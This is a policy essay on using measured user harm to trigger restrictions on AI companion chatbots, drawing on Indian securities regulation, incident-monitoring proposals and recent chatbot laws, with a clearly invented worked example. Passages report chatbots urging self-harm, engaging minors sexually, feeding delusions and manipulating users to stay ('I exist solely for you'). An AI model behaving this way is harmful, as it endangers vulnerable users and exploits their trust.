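# Using measured user harm to trigger restrictions on AI products

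## How securities regulators turn loss studies into restrictions

Securities regulators supervise the markets in shares, bonds and contracts based on them. Part of their job is to protect retail customers, the members of the public who trade with their own money. Some regulators collect account records, work out how many customers lost money on a product, and restrict the product or who may buy it if the losses look bad enough. An AI regulator could similarly commission studies of how often a product harms its users, then restrict its features or who may use it when the figures pass a set level.

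The question comes up mostly over companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products for that purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Parents, clinicians and some regulators allege that chatbots have encouraged self-harm, fed delusions, made users dependent and engaged minors in sexual conversation. The allegations vary in strength, and much of the dispute is over whether anyone could count such harms.

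Trading losses are relatively easy to count. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) counted them, imposed restrictions, and then counted them again, and it has published most of its analysis.

### Counting the losers

Equity derivatives are futures and options whose value depends on shares or share indices. Options matter most in the Indian case. The buyer of an option pays a premium for the right to trade at a fixed price on a set date, the expiry, and loses the whole premium if the market ends on the wrong side of that price. Of every 100 rupees that individuals traded in derivatives in the 2018 financial year, 2 went into options on share indices. By 2024 it was 41, according to SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Measures to strengthen index derivatives framework*. (Indian financial years end in March, so the 2018 year ended in March 2018.)

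Loss studies estimate how many customers lose money. SEBI published its first, *Analysis of Profit and Loss of Individual Traders dealing in Equity F&O* (futures and options), in January 2023. It used client-level records from the ten brokers with the most individual trading, which handled about 67% of individuals' turnover. The sample held 4.52 million people in the 2022 financial year, compared with 710,000 three years earlier. SEBI took each person's realised profit or loss for the year and subtracted brokerage, taxes and exchange fees. After these costs, 89% of traders had lost money, and those who did lost about 110,000 rupees each on average.

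SEBI's first step, announced when it released the study, was to require new risk disclosures from brokers and exchanges (SEBI, 2023). According to the Ministry of Finance's *Regulations for Retail Investors* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, brokers must now tell customers at log-in that 9 out of 10 individual traders lost money in the 2022 financial year. The number of individuals trading derivatives on the National Stock Exchange still rose from 5.1 million in 2022 to 9.6 million in 2024.

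That growth prompted SEBI to do a second count, which it published in September 2024. *Analysis of Profits & Losses in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY22-FY24)* widened the sample to fifteen brokers, who served about 90% of individual traders, and added up each person's results over three financial years. Of 11.3 million people, 93% lost money. The whole group, including those who made money, lost a net 1.81 trillion rupees. In the 2024 financial year, 85% of individuals lost money before fees and other costs, and 91% lost money after them. That same year, firms trading on their own account made gross profits of about 330 billion rupees and foreign portfolio investors made about 280 billion. Firms that used trading algorithms made nearly all of these profits. More than three-quarters of the individuals who lost money kept trading after two losing years in a row.

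### From the count to the rules

SEBI published its proposals before the second study appeared. In its July 2024 consultation paper, it relied on the 89% figure and on new exchange data showing that about 85% of individuals trading index derivatives lost money before costs in the 2024 financial year. SEBI said it convened an expert group because of these losses and a surge of speculation in index options, most of it on the day a contract expires.

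Options attract speculation near expiry because they get cheaper as the market has less time left to move. In SEBI's illustration, the premium half an hour before expiry could be a fifth or less of the previous day's closing price, which made the option an "enticing lottery ticket" for some individuals. By mid-2024, a weekly index contract expired on every trading day of the week, so such options were easy to find. In one weekly contract on the Sensex, a leading share index, 96% of the turnover in the last five days came on expiry day. SEBI knew from the 89% loss rate that traders were losing money, but it needed this evidence of how they traded to decide which feature of the product to restrict.

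SEBI issued the rules on 1 October 2024 in *Measures to Strengthen Equity Index Derivatives Framework for Increased Investor Protection* (2024). From that November, each exchange could offer weekly contracts on only one benchmark index, and the minimum value of a new index contract rose from 500,000 rupees to 1.5 million. From February 2025, brokers had to collect the premium from option buyers up front, so that customers could not take positions larger than their collateral. On expiry day, option sellers had to post an extra 2% margin (a deposit against losses), and traders lost a margin discount for holding offsetting contracts with later expiry dates. Exchanges also had to check position limits at least four times during the day as well as at the close.

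All six rules changed the product or the terms of trading it, and none required brokers to test their customers. SEBI's circular did describe the larger contract as an "inbuilt suitability and appropriateness criteria", but contract size filters traders only by money, so it can admit a rich novice while excluding a careful trader with small savings. Money also does not separate winners from losers very well. In the 2024 financial year, 92% of traders who declared an income below 500,000 rupees made a loss, as did 75% of those who declared between 2.5 million and 10 million.

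### Four steps

Without the finance, the practice comes down to four steps: define the harm, count it, restrict, and count again.

SEBI defined harm as any net loss on derivatives, however small. Of the 10.5 million people who lost money in the second study, about 3.9 million lost 10,000 rupees or less over three years, while some 400,000 bore 55% of the losses. If SEBI had counted only people who lost more than 100,000 rupees, its headline figure would have been about 24% instead of 93%, based on its own breakdown. The definition also includes people who bought options to insure shares they owned and were content to lose the premium. They cannot explain most of the figure, because many traders had nothing to insure. The columnist Ananth Narayan reports in Business Standard's *Getting equity derivatives right* (2026) that 35% of those active in the 2025 and 2026 financial years held no shares.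 A regulator still has to define harm before counting it, and chatbot use has no obvious equivalent of a net loss. A hospital admission after self-harm would count as harm on almost any definition, but it is much harder to classify the case of a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night and says it helps.

The count produces an incidence, which is the number of new cases of a harm in a period divided by the number of people exposed (the denominator). If 200 of a chatbot's 100,000 users come to harm in a year, the incidence is 0.2%. Changing the denominator can affect the result as much as changing the number of cases. Suppose all 200 belong to a group of 10,000 heavy users who talk to the chatbot for hours every day. The incidence in that group is 2%, ten times as high, and both figures are correct. SEBI had a similar choice of denominator in its first study. The loss rate was 83% among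 people who made five trades or fewer in the year, 90% among those who traded more often, and 94% among the frequent traders after staff excluded the most extreme winners and losers.

For the third step, a regulator needs product intervention power, which is the legal power to ban or limit the sale, marketing or features of a product for some or all customers. Examples include SEBI's rule limiting each exchange to weekly contracts on one index, and European regulators' 2018 cap on borrowing to trade contracts for difference, which are bets on a price change. SEBI acted under a 1992 statute that lets it protect investors by whatever measures it thinks fit. Few regulators have such broad power over software.

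A regulator can also leave the product alone and restrict who may buy it. That brings in two further terms, which people often run together:

- Suitability is the match between a product's risks and a particular customer's needs, means and vulnerabilities. An index option that expires tomorrow may suit a fund manager who wants to insure a portfolio overnight. It does not suit a student who is trading the rent.
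- An appropriateness test is a narrower check that a customer understands a product's risks before using it. A broker might ask, for instance, whether an option can expire worthless, and turn away anyone who gets the answer wrong. The student could easily pass.

SEBI has so far declined to introduce an aptitude test for retail traders. Its chair, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, told PTI (2025) that a test might be regulatory overreach and asked who would set it, how people would take it and what would count as a pass. Pandey also thought people should decide for themselves what to do with their own money. Brokers already make basic checks, such as requiring six months of bank statements or a minimum holding of securities. By October 2026, they wanted stronger checks but had not yet discussed what form these should take, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026).

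SEBI then repeated its count, using data from thirteen brokers. *Comparative study of growth in Equity Derivatives Segment vis-à-vis Cash Market* found that 91% of individuals lost money in the 2025 financial year, the same share as the year before. The earliest of the new rules had been in force for only about four months of that year. Total losses fell by 18% the following year, according to IANS's *SEBI curbs retail F&O losses by 18 pc in FY26* (2026). Comparisons like these depend on the definition and the sample staying the same. SEBI kept its definition, but its sample went from ten brokers to fifteen to thirteen. That change probably matters little when nine in ten traders lose money in every count, but it would matter a good deal for a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

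The AI proposal includes a trigger, which is a level of measured harm, fixed in advance, at which a regulator must act or consider acting. SEBI named no such level in its October 2024 circular, and its conduct does not suggest that it was using one. In January 2023, a loss rate of 89% led to a warning. Twenty months later, a rate of about 91% accompanied restrictions. The loss rate had barely changed, but the number of traders had nearly doubled and trading had become concentrated on expiry days.

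Narayan defends this gradual approach in Business Standard. He argues that markets are complex and abrupt intervention can have unintended consequences, so unless a market has seriously failed, a regulator should move step by step, using data and consultation. His argument has some merit, and the consultation did change the final rules. But waiting also had a drawback, because many more people were trading by the time SEBI acted. Under a trigger of, say, 80%, SEBI would have had to consider restrictions in January 2023, based on a year in which 5.1 million individuals traded. When it did act, its latest annual figure was 9.6 million.

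## The case for restricting AI products when measured harm passes a threshold

A trigger is meant to prevent delays like SEBI's. Once a regulator has set a threshold, it has to respond publicly when measured harm exceeds it. The regulator also has a reason to hold back when measured harm is low, even if the news coverage is frightening. Companies know the threshold before they build the product. Nobody has to decide whether companion chatbots are good or bad in general, only whether more users of a given feature come to harm than would have without it.

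A trigger applied product by product can also spare products that cause little or no harm. Suppose ten companies sell companion chatbots and two of them cause nearly all the harm. The trigger would restrict only those two, so the other eight would keep customers they would lose under a ban on the whole category.

A harm threshold also rewards a company for making its chatbot safer than its rivals', which a category ban does not. A company just above the threshold can get its restricted feature back by reducing the measured harm, and its engineers probably know better than any regulator how to do that. They may also know how to lower the measurement without reducing the harm, for instance by making complaints harder to file, so someone outside the company has to do the measuring.

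Several authors support parts of this proposal. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls for oversight to tighten as a type of harm moves through defined phases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a national reporting scheme for mental health harm linked to AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) advises Britain's financial regulator to prepare graded interventions, with thresholds based partly on observed harm. None of the three makes the whole proposal, though someone else may have.

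Legislators already use definitions of harm to decide what AI companies must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU's AI Act gives companies ten days to report a death, and California's SB 53 gives them fifteen days to report most "critical safety incidents". An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Crossing one of these thresholds triggers a report but does not in itself limit the product.

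### Phases of an AI harm

Abraham and colleagues start from a weakness in public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports. When reports of some harm double, the product may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have taken an interest. Public health agencies have a similar problem with disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic they could not count cases precisely, so they classed the outbreak by phase and matched their measures to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI harms:

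1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded a case, perhaps because nobody has looked.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Cases appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion, unmitigated.** Cases grow faster than use does, and nobody has effective controls in place.
4. **Endemic, unmitigated.** The rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. **Endemic, mitigated.** Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
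6. **Rare, mitigated.** Cases are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A harm's phase depends largely on how high its rate is compared with its own average over time and whether the rate has risen over the past three months. If the rate has clearly risen, the harm is in rapid expansion. If the rate is high but no longer rising, the harm is endemic and unmitigated. The model also estimates the chance that a harm will stay in its phase or move to another. In the paper's hypothetical example, a harm that is now rare has a 65% chance of staying rare over the forecast period and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly. Harms in the early phases can only stay where they are or move forward, but those in later phases can move back if a safeguard stops working.

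Oversight would then depend on the phase. Regulators would do little more than watch for harms in the first two phases, and would send investigators when a harm was expanding rapidly or had become endemic without controls. Under the EU's AI Act, reaching either of those later phases could bring closer supervision, targeted audits or changes to codes of practice. In California, crossing a phase threshold set in advance could bring heavier reporting duties. Some safety rules would apply in every phase, for example where vulnerable people use the system. The proposal does not set a level of harm at which a regulator should close a feature.

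They tested the model on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. They assigned each month a phase twice, once using 75 news-based incidents from the AI Incident Database and once using the official collision reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so the news-based phases provided almost no information about the official ones.

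Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert panels should declare the phases, using the data as one input, and they reject automatic triggers based on counts. That is a good argument against a trigger based on news reports, but a much weaker one against a trigger that uses mandatory reports and a proper denominator, which California had. A trigger can also require a regulator to consider acting while leaving the decision to a panel.

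Another difficulty with measuring a harm against its own average is that a product that has been equally dangerous since launch will look normal. Something similar happened when the paper applied its model to deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. Its six-phase rules classed deepfake incidents since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated. The paper labelled them "unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any intervention had reduced the risk at a structural level. The correction seems right, but a trigger for restrictions would also need an absolute level of harm.

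### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Under the UK's Yellow Card scheme, doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the scheme to cover AI-related mental health harm. Their main concern is what they call AI-associated psychosis, the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms, usually delusions, during intensive chatbot use. They argue that the relevant knowledge is scattered because clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have powers but "no signal to act on".

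The proposal would connect psychiatrists, researchers, developers and regulators in a loop of detecting, reporting, understanding and mitigating harm. A psychiatrist who meets a patient with new delusions would ask about chatbots as routinely as about drugs, including which product the patient used, for how many hours, whether at night, whether the patient thinks it is conscious, and what happened when the patient stopped using it. The psychiatrist would then file a report. Researchers and developers would look for patterns across reports and change the model, and the regulator would check that they had done so. Developers would also give users and families an easy way to report harm.

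Reports from people can catch problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, and a user's slow slide into delusion is probably harder for software to detect. Filing a report for each patient would also avoid the question, which Sidhu and colleagues list as open, of whether the same failure repeated across many users counts as one incident or many.

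Still, Yellow Card reports can't show how common harm is, because they count cases without counting users. A well-publicised suicide could double the number of reports without any change in the product. Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that dramatic cases are more likely to come to light, and that nobody has good data on heavy users who come to no apparent harm. They also accept that a chatbot may sometimes supply the subject of a delusion without causing it. They sensibly attach no threshold or restriction to their scheme. In a trigger system, the regulator would naturally use it to decide where to commission a harm study.

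### Which body would act

SEBI could restrict index options because it regulated the exchanges and brokers that sold them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates retail finance in Britain, has no such power over the companies that make chatbots. British law gives it authority over particular activities, such as advising on investments, and over the firms that need its permission to carry them out. The boundary around those activities is called the regulatory perimeter.

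Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review of AI in retail finance for its board and published the results in July 2026. In the review's consumer research, around 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realised they would have no formal route to compensation. Mills recommended that the FCA spend the next three to six months examining how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might follow. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change what the FCA regulates, or change nothing.

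The Mills Review is also the closest an official body has come to proposing a trigger in this area. It advises the FCA to monitor evidence of harm and prepare "graduated intervention tools", with thresholds that focus on observed consumer harm, market distortion or attempts to exploit gaps between rules, but it gives no numbers for those thresholds. It identifies the Designated Activities Regime as a possible legal route. The Treasury can use this regime to regulate a single activity without making the company seek full authorisation, which would suit a rule aimed at one feature.

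The FCA says it currently lacks the power to act. David Geale, an FCA executive director, told a House of Lords committee on 2 September 2026 that "we can only put requirements on regulated firms" and that Parliament decides what the FCA regulates, according to Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. A peer had pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over work from price comparison websites, which the FCA regulates. Geale replied that people can buy through those websites but not yet through ChatGPT.

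*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) challenges the FCA's position that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. But the FCA does not seem eager to expand its role. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FCA was incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work and urging AI providers to clarify the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance. Three days later, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out pressing for new laws.

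Even a wider FCA perimeter would only help with financial harm. The FCA is an obvious body to act if a chatbot persuades someone to make a ruinous investment, but it has no particular expertise in self-harm or delusions. The MHRA has that kind of expertise, but a chatbot sold as a friend is not usually a medical device. A trigger for companion chatbots would therefore probably need legislation that names a regulator and gives it product intervention power.

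A harm trigger would also work only if there were someone to regulate. Abraham and colleagues point out that after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its tests and several states investigated. Deepfake tools, by contrast, had spread through thousands of copies online before any authority could respond, and nobody could recall them. The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* notes that the largest models come from American companies, but even then, a companion chatbot that runs on a company's servers is more like the cars. A model that people download and run at home is more like the deepfake tools, so a trigger would do little to restrict it.

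### An invented rule, worked through

The following rule and all its figures are invented. The rule covers a companion chatbot that sends unprompted messages to users who have not opened the app for a few hours. The regulator measures emergency hospital treatment for self-harm within twelve months among users aged 18 to 24. It chooses this harm because hospitals already record it.

For a year, the company leaves the messages on for 200,000 randomly chosen users in this age group and switches them off for another 200,000. Hospitals treat 1,000 of the users who get the messages and 800 of those who don't, so the incidences are 0.5% and 0.4%. Since chance decided who got the messages, the second figure is roughly what the incidence in the first group would have been without them. The regulator can then estimate the excess incidence, which is the incidence among users minus the incidence the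 same people would have had without the product, or in this case without the feature. It comes to 0.1 percentage points, or 100 extra cases a year for every 100,000 users. This is a net figure, so it already accounts for any lonely people the messages keep out of hospital.

Some of the gap could be luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference like this is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

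where p₁ and p₂ are the two incidences and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users. Here the margin is about 41 cases per 100,000, which gives a range of 59 to 141. The regulator applies the rule to the lower end of the range, so the company gets the benefit of the doubt:

| Lower end of the range (extra cases per 100,000 users a year) | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | The company must warn users in the group |
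| Above 50 | The messages are off by default, and users can turn them on |
| Above 100 | The company must close the feature to the group |

At 59, the messages go off by default. The order expires after eighteen months unless a new count supports it.

The company now rewrites the feature so that the messages stop at night, and stop altogether once a user mentions self-harm. It tests the new version on volunteers from the same age group, again with 200,000 users on each side. Hospitals treat 840 people who received the messages and 800 who did not. The excess is 20 per 100,000 and the margin is 40, so the range runs from −20 to 60. The order lapses because the lower end is below zero. This does not show that the new version is harmless, since it could still be causing as many as 60 extra cases per 100,000. If the counts had again been 1,000 and 800, the regulator would have renewed the order.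 If the company had refused to hand over its records, the order would have stayed in force until it did.

The figures of 50 and 100 are value judgements and can't be derived from data. Abraham and colleagues leave the design of thresholds to future research, which they think should weigh the damage to society from false alarms against the damage from missed harms. European securities regulators must meet a legal test before they restrict a product, and an AI regulator would presumably face one too.

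The rule is also too lenient on small companies. Suppose a rival with a tenth as many users has an equally harmful feature, so that hospitals treat 100 of 20,000 users who get the messages and 80 of 20,000 who don't. The excess is the same, but the range now runs from −31 to 231 per 100,000 users, and the rival does not even have to issue a warning. The regulator could pool all the products that share the feature, but it would then risk restricting safe products along with harmful ones, which the trigger was supposed to avoid.

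### Harm while the count runs

In the invented example, 200 extra people went to hospital during the year of counting. If the regulator then spent six months checking the figures, with the messages back on for all 400,000 users, there would be about 200 more. The count did no damage compared with doing nothing, since it switched the messages off for half the group, but restricting the feature on first suspicion would have prevented these extra hospital visits. The harm that occurs during the wait is the main objection to requiring a measured threshold, and it is most serious when the harm is death, because a later restriction cannot reverse it.

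Real counts could easily be slower. In the self-driving data that Abraham and colleagues used, incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the news-based record. AI products also change faster than index options. Mills counted more than 20 frontier models released between late 2025 and the review's publication in July 2026. A company may withdraw a model before a regulator finishes a year-long study of it.

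Defenders of a trigger can reply that a regulator need not wait for the full count. It can impose a temporary measure on weaker evidence and let it lapse unless better evidence arrives. European regulators' 2018 cap on borrowing to trade contracts for difference began as a three-month measure that they had to keep renewing. In the invented case, the regulator might find after six months that there were 500 hospital cases with the messages and 400 without. At a yearly rate, that is still an excess of 100 per 100,000, but the range is wider, from 41 to 159, and its lower end is below the 50 needed to switch the messages off by default. A temporary rule could require only that the central estimate exceed 50. The messages would then be off by default after six months, which would prevent up to 100 of the year's 200 extra cases.

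Switching the messages off for everyone also ends the comparison. When the temporary measure expires, the regulator has the same six months of data it started with, and must either renew the measure on evidence it called provisional or let the feature return. It could instead switch the messages off only for the users who seem most at risk, such as those who have mentioned self-harm to the chatbot, and continue the comparison among the rest. The regulator would then learn less about the people it is most worried about, but protecting them seems worth that loss.

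Frequent checks also bring false alarms, because a regulator that looks at the figures every month will eventually see a bad month by chance. How much a false alarm matters depends on the restriction it triggers. Losing unprompted messages for a few months is a small imposition, especially if users can turn them back on. Abruptly losing an AI companion that someone talks to every night could do harm, so a regulator should require stronger evidence before closing a whole service, even for a short time.

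Yellow Cards could prompt temporary measures even sooner, since a cluster of reports may appear months before any harm study has results. But because each card reports harm that has already happened, even the fastest version of this system would act only after some people had been harmed.

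## The case for restricting first and requiring proof of safety

Medicines regulators work in the opposite order from SEBI, requiring a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before anyone can buy it. Some lawyers, parents and child safety groups want governments to treat companion chatbots the same way, at least for children. They think a trigger puts the burden of proof on the wrong party, because the company can keep selling while the regulator gathers evidence. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues that in every month of delay "the entire population of users serves as the test population".

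### Three layers of harm

Bernstein sorts the harms of companion chatbots into three layers: missing guardrails, designs that keep people hooked, and damage to social skills.

Chatbots without guardrails have urged users to hurt themselves, engaged minors in simulated sex and, in some cases, contributed to psychosis. Bernstein's evidence comes largely from lawsuits, test conversations and clinical reports, which show that such things happen but not how often. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated social AI companions an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18 after its testers posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Replika and Nomi and the chatbots produced sexual content and dangerous advice.

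A test like this can reveal a defect without counting victims, just as a car whose brakes fail on a test track can be recalled before anyone knows how many drivers have crashed. But a tester who tries to provoke a chatbot learns what it can be made to say, which may differ from what it says to most teenagers. The rating also covers a whole category of products but is based on only a few of them.

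The second layer comes from the business model, because companies that earn more when people stay longer give their chatbots human voices and invented life stories, and make them flatter users. Bernstein quotes an example in which a user wants to leave and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Bernstein thinks adolescents are especially easy to manipulate this way, because the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop before the parts that control impulses.

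The evidence of harm is thinnest for social skills. The worry is that children learn to handle disagreement and embarrassment from other children, and a chatbot that always reassures them offers no practice. The American Psychological Association warns that companion chatbots may displace real friendships. Bernstein also cites a fall in the time Americans aged 15 to 24 spend with friends in person, from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024. Most of those years came before companion chatbots were common, so something else must explain much of the fall.

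### Approval before sale, recall afterwards

Regulators have treated some stand-alone software as a medical device since 2013, but only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A company can stay outside those rules by selling its chatbot as a friend. Bernstein would close this loophole by replacing the test of intent with a test of impact. Software with a real effect on health would then need oversight, whatever its maker called it. But someone has to establish the impact before the rules can apply, so the proposal still depends on evidence. Bernstein treats the impact of companion chatbots as already demonstrated, which is reasonable for the effects of missing guardrails but much less so for effects on social skills.

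Before launching a new companion chatbot, a company would have to show that the chatbot keeps within its guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. The company could check the guardrails in a few days with thousands of simulated conversations. It would need real users, and probably several months, to learn whether the chatbot fosters excessive use. It is hard to see how any company could show before launch that its product will not displace human relationships.

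Approval also comes too late for chatbots already on sale, and a company can change a chatbot after a regulator has approved it. Bernstein therefore regards recall as the most urgent tool. American regulators can order companies to recall cars and medical devices, but they rarely need to, because the threat of an order usually leads companies to act first. Carmakers now carry out some recalls through software updates, and a chatbot company could switch off a harmful feature the same way. Companies would have to report adverse effects and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with a companion chatbot. No American agency can yet order such a recall, so Congress would have to give the power to an existing regulator or create a new one.

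Bernstein also argues that competition deters companies from making their chatbots less addictive, because the first to do so would lose users to its rivals. A minimum safety standard for all companies removes that disadvantage. If restrictions were instead triggered product by product, an addictive product would keep its advantage until the regulator had finished measuring its harm.

Neither a refusal nor a recall would be final. Bernstein points out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) initially rejects more than a third of drug applications and lists their deficiencies. Most companies that fix the problems and apply again eventually win approval.

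### The same figures under the opposite burden

The invented trial of unprompted messages shows how much the burden of proof matters. The rewritten feature's estimated effect ranged from 20 fewer to 60 more cases per 100,000 users, and the restriction lapsed under the trigger's rules.

Now suppose the company must show that the feature causes fewer than 50 extra cases per 100,000. The regulator looks at the upper end of the range instead. That is 60, which is above the limit, so the messages stay off even though the data are the same.

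Requiring proof of safety is too harsh on a small rival with 20,000 users in each group, although the trigger was too lenient on it. Even if hospitals treated 80 people in each group, showing no sign of harm, the range for the difference would run from −124 to 124 per 100,000 users. With equal rates, the rival would need about 122,000 users in each group to get the upper end below 50. A large company could manage that, but a start-up with a harmless product might never be able to prove it is safe. A regulator could let small companies pool their trials, or accept weaker proof from them and limit how many people they may serve.

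### What lawmakers have done

Several governments have restricted chatbots for minors, or plan to, without first measuring how many come to harm.

New York has gone furthest among them. The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars twelve chatbot features for minors. It does not ban companion chatbots for under-18s, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the state's bill would. Among other things, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter, offer personal opinions or promote self-harm. The law also reaches well beyond companion apps, covering any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language, including ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and similar tools only if they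 cannot discuss anything else.

Companies may offer the barred features only to users whose age they have checked, so adults who decline the check lose them too. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text does not define what counts as one violation. If each child counted as one, a company with 100,000 underage users in the state could face a penalty of $2.5 billion.

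New York's youth chatbot safety law contains no findings about harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that at the signing Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, had cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT.

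The news article *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reported a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. These figures measure exposure and could serve as the denominator of an incidence rate, but they do not show how many teenagers have come to harm.

The federal GUARD Act would go further and bar under-18s from companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves looked on, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The version the committee sent to the full Congress raises the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. It also makes it a crime, punishable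 by a fine of up to $250,000, to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that induces minors to kill or injure themselves.

The bill's findings describe what companions can do, such as manipulating emotions or producing sexual content, but give no rates. The Senate had also heard from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after using Character.AI. She testified that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed him, K-12 Dive reported.

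The GUARD Act is not yet law. It was placed on the Senate calendar on 11 May 2026, the last step recorded in Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*. A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let children use chatbots through family accounts that their parents control, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Bernstein does not count laws with parental consent as recalls, since some children keep access and many get round parental controls. The House passed its own online safety bill for children in June, but a competing Senate measure left its future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

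The British government plans to ban social media for under-16s. It expects to publish the first regulations by the end of 2026 and bring in the changes in spring 2027, according to the culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026). The *Fact sheet* names platforms including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, and deals with AI chatbots separately. The ban would presumably still cut younger teenagers off from My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. To justify acting, the department cites a consultation in which nine in ten parents supported the ban and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. Those figures measure public support, not how often children come to harm.

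In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. Under the draft, a minor would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and a person would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would also trigger a safety assessment, regardless of how many users the service had harmed.

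### A recall with no way back

Bernstein argues that bans like New York's and the GUARD Act are really recalls, because a company can return to the market once it has made its product safe. The description is appealing and answers the complaint that governments are outlawing a technology, but it does not quite fit the text of the measures.

A carmaker can sell the same car again once it fixes the brakes, but New York's law gives a company no way to restore any of the twelve features by showing that they do no harm. The company can keep serving minors if it removes them. The GUARD Act has no such route either. If a trial of 400,000 teenagers found that a chatbot with a name and a personality made them less lonely and caused no extra self-harm, both laws would treat that chatbot exactly as before.

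Such a trial would also be hard to run. New York makes no exception for research on minors. The GUARD Act covers only companions available to the public, so a closed trial might be lawful, but good results would not lift the ban. Companies would therefore have little reason to pay for the safety research Bernstein wants from them.

California comes closer to requiring proof of safety. A law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But the audit checks compliance with the law, so a company could pass and still have a harmful product.

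Lawmakers could make their bans more like Bernstein's recall by adding a procedure for lifting them. They would have to name a body to judge the evidence, set the level of harm it would tolerate and allow supervised trials. The result would be much like a trigger, except that the restriction would come first and the company would have to pay to measure the harm.

### Severe, irreversible and slow harms

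Restricting first makes most sense when wrongly allowing a feature would do much more harm than wrongly restricting it. For example, teenagers lose very little if a regulator wrongly stops chatbots from pleading with users to stay, but some may become dependent or even die if it wrongly allows the pleas. Sexual role-play with minors is an even clearer case, since it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify waiting to measure the harm.

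The argument is weaker for restricting whole companion chatbots, because they may also prevent some deaths. Bernstein cites research by Maples and colleagues on students who used Replika, in which 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports do not show what would have happened without the chatbot. But if even some of them are right, a ban on companions could also lead to deaths, so a regulator could not settle the matter by appealing to caution.

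Restricting a product later also does more harm if users have become attached to it in the meantime. Bernstein notes that adults in relationships with AI companions have been greatly distressed when a company changed the chatbot's personality. That is a good reason to act before millions of teenagers form such attachments, but also to be careful with those who already have. The GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, until the user proved they were an adult, so a lonely 16-year-old would lose the companion overnight. The bill could instead give teenagers a few weeks' notice and offer them help from a person.

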